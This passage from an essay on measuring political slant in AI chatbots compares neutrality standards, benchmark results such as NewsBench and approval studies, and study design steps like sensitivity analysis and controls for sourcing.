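| Equal treatment of matching requests | Essays arguing yes and no must be equally good | Essays for and against must be equally good |
| Midpoint of public opinion | As confident a "yes" as the average person would give | The average person's position, even if it favours one side |
| Balance between parties | Equal weight for each party's view | Equal weight for each party's view |
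| Fidelity to evidence | Yes | The likely effects, but no verdict on whether they are worth the cost |

Suppose one chatbot says plainly that the climate is changing and gives both sides on carbon taxes, while another gives both sides on both questions. If the parties disagree about climate change, a measure based on party balance would rate the first chatbot slanted and the second neutral. A measure based on the evidence would instead rate the first neutral and treat the second as misleading.

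One solution is to use different standards for different kinds of questions. For NewsBench, Wilde and colleagues had senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals help write separate rules for factual, value-based, loaded, open-ended and directed prompts. Under these rules, a model should correct a false premise without overcorrecting, give both sides of a question about values, and carry out a request to argue for one side. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a companion paper, treats refusing to engage with a requested perspective as a failure of neutrality.

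This seems the most sensible approach, but somebody has to sort the questions. "Does immigration help the country?" is partly about wages and tax receipts and partly about what kind of country people want. NewsBench's full rules are proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it handles such cases.

Evidence is no easier to judge than balance. The NewsBench experts agreed more on whether an answer was neutral (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on whether individual claims were true (0.39). They mostly disagreed about how strictly to read a claim, such as whether "most states" held some opinion.

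NewsBench shows why neutrality and accuracy need separate scores. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest share of answers free of false claims (91.1%) but ranked third for neutrality (74.8%). Claude Opus 4.7 had more neutral answers (82.2%), but only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims.

Among Grok 4.3's answers that failed on neutrality and leaned clearly one way, 4.2 times as many leaned right as left. But in a Washington Post test published a month later, 40% of the same version's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. The tests used different prompts and word limits, so the results don't contradict each other, but either could have led to a headline about Grok's politics.

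### Equal approval in practice

Stray and colleagues tested their standard on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues. They took 200 questions from real Reddit posts and collected answers from five models. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, with a short paragraph from each side. Participants rated their approval without knowing which model had written an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages included:

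| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Grok's usual answers were almost perfectly even but less popular than the balanced ones. Grok falls short by this standard because another answer would have pleased both sides more.

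Approval also depends on how willing people are to hear their opponents. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one written for their side. Stray and colleagues attribute drops like this to people disliking any inclusion of the other side. Their study used only questions of values, so it doesn't show whether equal approval would reward accurate answers to factual questions.

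### Impossible, but worth approximating

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no standard can be fully neutral, because the moderate position between left and right is itself a political position, staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger, and even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance. Training data and human feedback add further biases, and a model that was neutral on average could still give slanted answers because its output is partly random.

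"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It" treats neutrality as a matter of degree. It describes eight ways to approximate it, including refusing to answer, presenting every reasonable view, labelling biased answers, and having many chatbots with different leanings. Each has drawbacks. For example, refusals can withhold useful information, and presenting every reasonable view requires deciding which views are reasonable.

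Some of the eight forms of neutrality also conflict. "Uniform neutrality" means treating all users alike, while "reflective neutrality" means mirroring each user's own leaning. A model that gives conservative quiz answers to a self-described conservative moves closer to reflective neutrality and further from uniform neutrality.

The argument is strong against any claim to have found the one true zero point, but comparisons between chatbots don't need one. Fisher and colleagues also argue that naming the approximation to neutrality is practical, because people can hold a developer to a promise of "reasonable pluralism" but can't check a promise of "neutrality".

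### Before collecting any answers

A defensible study begins with a written claim that includes the model's version, the date, the settings, the language and the kind of use. For example, a study can test the claim that "in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra with web search gave American users answers about federal policy that conservatives approved of less than liberals did," whereas "ChatGPT is biased" is too vague to test. The researcher should also choose the standard of neutrality before seeing the results, because they could otherwise pick whichever standard gives the answer they prefer.

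The prompts should resemble the kinds of use that the claim about slant covers. NewsBench takes 1,500 of its 3,135 prompts from online political discussions and adds prompts from experts and synthetic ones to cover rare cases. Reddit posts are more natural than quiz statements, but people may write differently on a forum than to a chatbot. AI companies could provide better samples from their own traffic.

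The mix of prompts can matter as much as the model. Suppose an assistant's average slant is −0.05 on neutral questions and −0.30 on emotionally charged ones, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If 10% of users' political questions are charged, its overall slant is

0.9 × (−0.05) + 0.1 × (−0.30) = −0.075

A test with equal numbers of each kind would give −0.175, more than twice as much. Stray and colleagues found that charged prompts lowered people's approval of the answers, so this choice matters.

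A claim about a model's slant should also state the language of the test. When Barmettler asked models the same Swiss political questions in different languages, GPT-5.4's answers were 98% consistent and Mistral's only 50%. An English-only test would be weak evidence of how that Mistral model answers in German.

### Controls and references

To avoid mistaking topic or reliability for slant, researchers can compare articles about the same event from outlets with similar reliability ratings. For a chatbot's prose, Li and colleagues suggest checking how much of a score can be predicted from simpler features, such as topic, length and style. In their example, which scored online comments for gratitude, topic features alone accounted for 78% of the variation in the score. But a comment's vocabulary is hard to separate from its gratitude, because words like "thanks" express gratitude directly.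 Political slant is also hard to separate from topic, so a link between the two is a warning but doesn't prove that the measure has failed.

They also propose rewriting each text to remove the quality being measured while keeping the topic, then subtracting one score from the other:

slant = score of the answer − score of the neutral rewrite

If an answer about immigration scores +0.40 and its neutral rewrite scores +0.35, only the +0.05 difference counts as slant. A language model can do the rewriting cheaply, but the reference then depends partly on how that model writes neutral text, so people from both parties should check a sample of the rewrites.

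Li and colleagues argue, against some other researchers, that such controls are necessary even when a measure correlates well with human labels. They point to programs that detect toxic language, which can agree with human raters because both wrongly mark African American dialect as toxic.

References should also come from different sources, because those with a common origin can share its flaws. The Washington Post reused the questions from the study of 10,007 Americans, and Stray and colleagues drew partly on its topics to choose their issues. All three found that most of the models they tested leaned left, but because of this overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

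The choice of topics matters because slant varies by topic. In Stray and colleagues' study, most of the models' usual answers about school vouchers and First Amendment protection for hate speech were more popular with the conservative side. A test mostly about such issues could have found a lean to the right.

Before scoring a chatbot, researchers should test the measure on texts with known politics from both sides. Stray and colleagues' approval scores do well on this test. Answers written for conservatives scored 0.26 higher with conservatives than with liberals, and those written for liberals scored 0.28 higher with liberals. A measure that detected only one side's texts, or placed one side's much closer to zero, would make a neutral chatbot hard to identify. Rozado's vocabulary score had this problem with RightwingGPT.

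### Every reasonable combination

Most studies involve several choices that researchers could reasonably have made differently, such as the wording of a prompt, the outlet ratings, the width of the centre band and the AI judge. In a sensitivity analysis, they repeat the calculation with every reasonable combination of these choices, report the full range of results and identify which choices caused it.

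Running one prompt many times is no substitute for varying its wording. *Navigating the digital spectrum* warns that turning off the randomness in a model's output can make a quiz score look stable while making it more sensitive to wording. In the same experiments, compressing the larger models to save memory had little effect on their scores, so a later study could reasonably test one version of each and test more wordings and languages instead.

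If 18 of 24 analyses find a lean to the left, that doesn't make the claim 75% likely to be true. A researcher could raise the share just by adding raters who define the centre the same way.

Standards of neutrality shouldn't be averaged together either. Each one needs its own result.

### Testing a common claim

The claim "this assistant leans left because it cites left-leaning outlets" could mean that the citations cause the lean or that they are evidence of it. The causal version is true only if the assistant cites left-leaning outlets more than a neutral assistant would, its answers lean left, and changing the sources would change the answers.

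Suppose the claim covers Americans' questions about federal policy in one month, and the researchers collect 400 realistic prompts. They decide in advance that a neutral assistant would cite left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the same proportion as they appear among the reliable articles its search returned. They then test every combination of three sets of outlet ratings, two rating formats (labels or exact scores), two reliability cut-offs, and two ways of treating unrated links, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 results.

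If the excess of left-leaning links ranged from 3 to 12 per 100, and chance couldn't explain even the smallest figure, the part of the claim about sources would be well supported. If the range ran from 6 too few left-leaning links per 100 to 9 too many, that part would be unproven.

Next, readers from both parties would rate the answers with all links and outlet names removed. The researchers would also run the prompts again while supplying the sources themselves, with equal numbers of articles from left and right, matched by event and reliability. Here are three possible results, with invented average ratings from −1 (left) to +1 (right):

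| Slant with the assistant's own sources | Slant with balanced sources | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | −0.04 | The claim is right: most of the lean comes from the sources |
| −0.20 | −0.19 | The assistant leans left, but its sources aren't the reason |
| −0.01 | 0.00 | The answers don't lean left, whatever the links look like |

The weaker claim, that links are evidence of a lean, needs a different check, which Jacobs and Wallach call predictive validity. A score should predict related things that weren't used to calculate it. Readers who can't see the links should rate answers with more left-leaning links as further left, even when the answers are about the same topic. If they don't, a count of links is a poor guide to slant in the text, as it seems to have been for Truth Search.

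### Is this too expensive?

The full procedure can require a lot of computing and data collection. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors, and Stray and colleagues collected more than 200,000 ratings. But both teams released their data, so a researcher with a new benchmark can run it on some of the same 53 models and compare the rankings. Anyone with a new AI judge can test it on the 1,600 answers that people have already rated.

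A small survey is also affordable. If five Democrats and five Republicans each read 200 answers and spent two minutes on each, the work would take about 67 hours and cost about $1,000 at $15 an hour. Ten readers can't represent the country, but they could reveal that an AI judge is mistaking an answer's topic for a political slant.

The effort put into measuring slant should depend on how the result will be used. A reporter comparing two chatbots can do less than a government agency that might cancel a contract over a model's bias.

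### Are there too many possible analyses?

Adcock and Collier write that researchers have a real but limited choice of definitions, and that flexibility doesn't mean "everything is up for grabs". This is a good reply to another objection, that no result will ever survive because a determined critic can always find one more analysis.

The same applies to the later choices. An analysis belongs in the set only if it fits the written claim and somebody could defend it without knowing the result. For example, an analysis could rate The Guardian as "left" or "lean left", but not as right-wing. Publishing the list of choices in advance, and asking critics from both parties to add to it, would make it harder to leave out inconvenient ones.

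Some claims will still fail because reasonable choices give opposite answers. In those cases, the researcher can often make a narrower claim that holds up, such as that one assistant cites outlets further to the left than another does.

### When one outlet rating is enough

One organisation's outlet ratings are good enough when the claim is about outlets, doesn't depend on where the centre is, and involves a difference too large for disagreement between raters to explain. Suppose an update cut the share of an assistant's links that go to outlets such as Fox News and One America News Network from 60% to 5%, on the same questions. Ratings from any of the main organisations would show its sources moving left, and paying for two more sets would add little.

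A single set of ratings is also fine for choosing which answers to examine. A team with 10,000 answers could use outlet ratings to find the 200 with the most lopsided links, then have people read those.

One set of ratings isn't enough to call an individual article or answer slanted, or to place an assistant slightly left or right of neutral. Even where one set is enough, the researcher should name the rater and the date, since ratings change.
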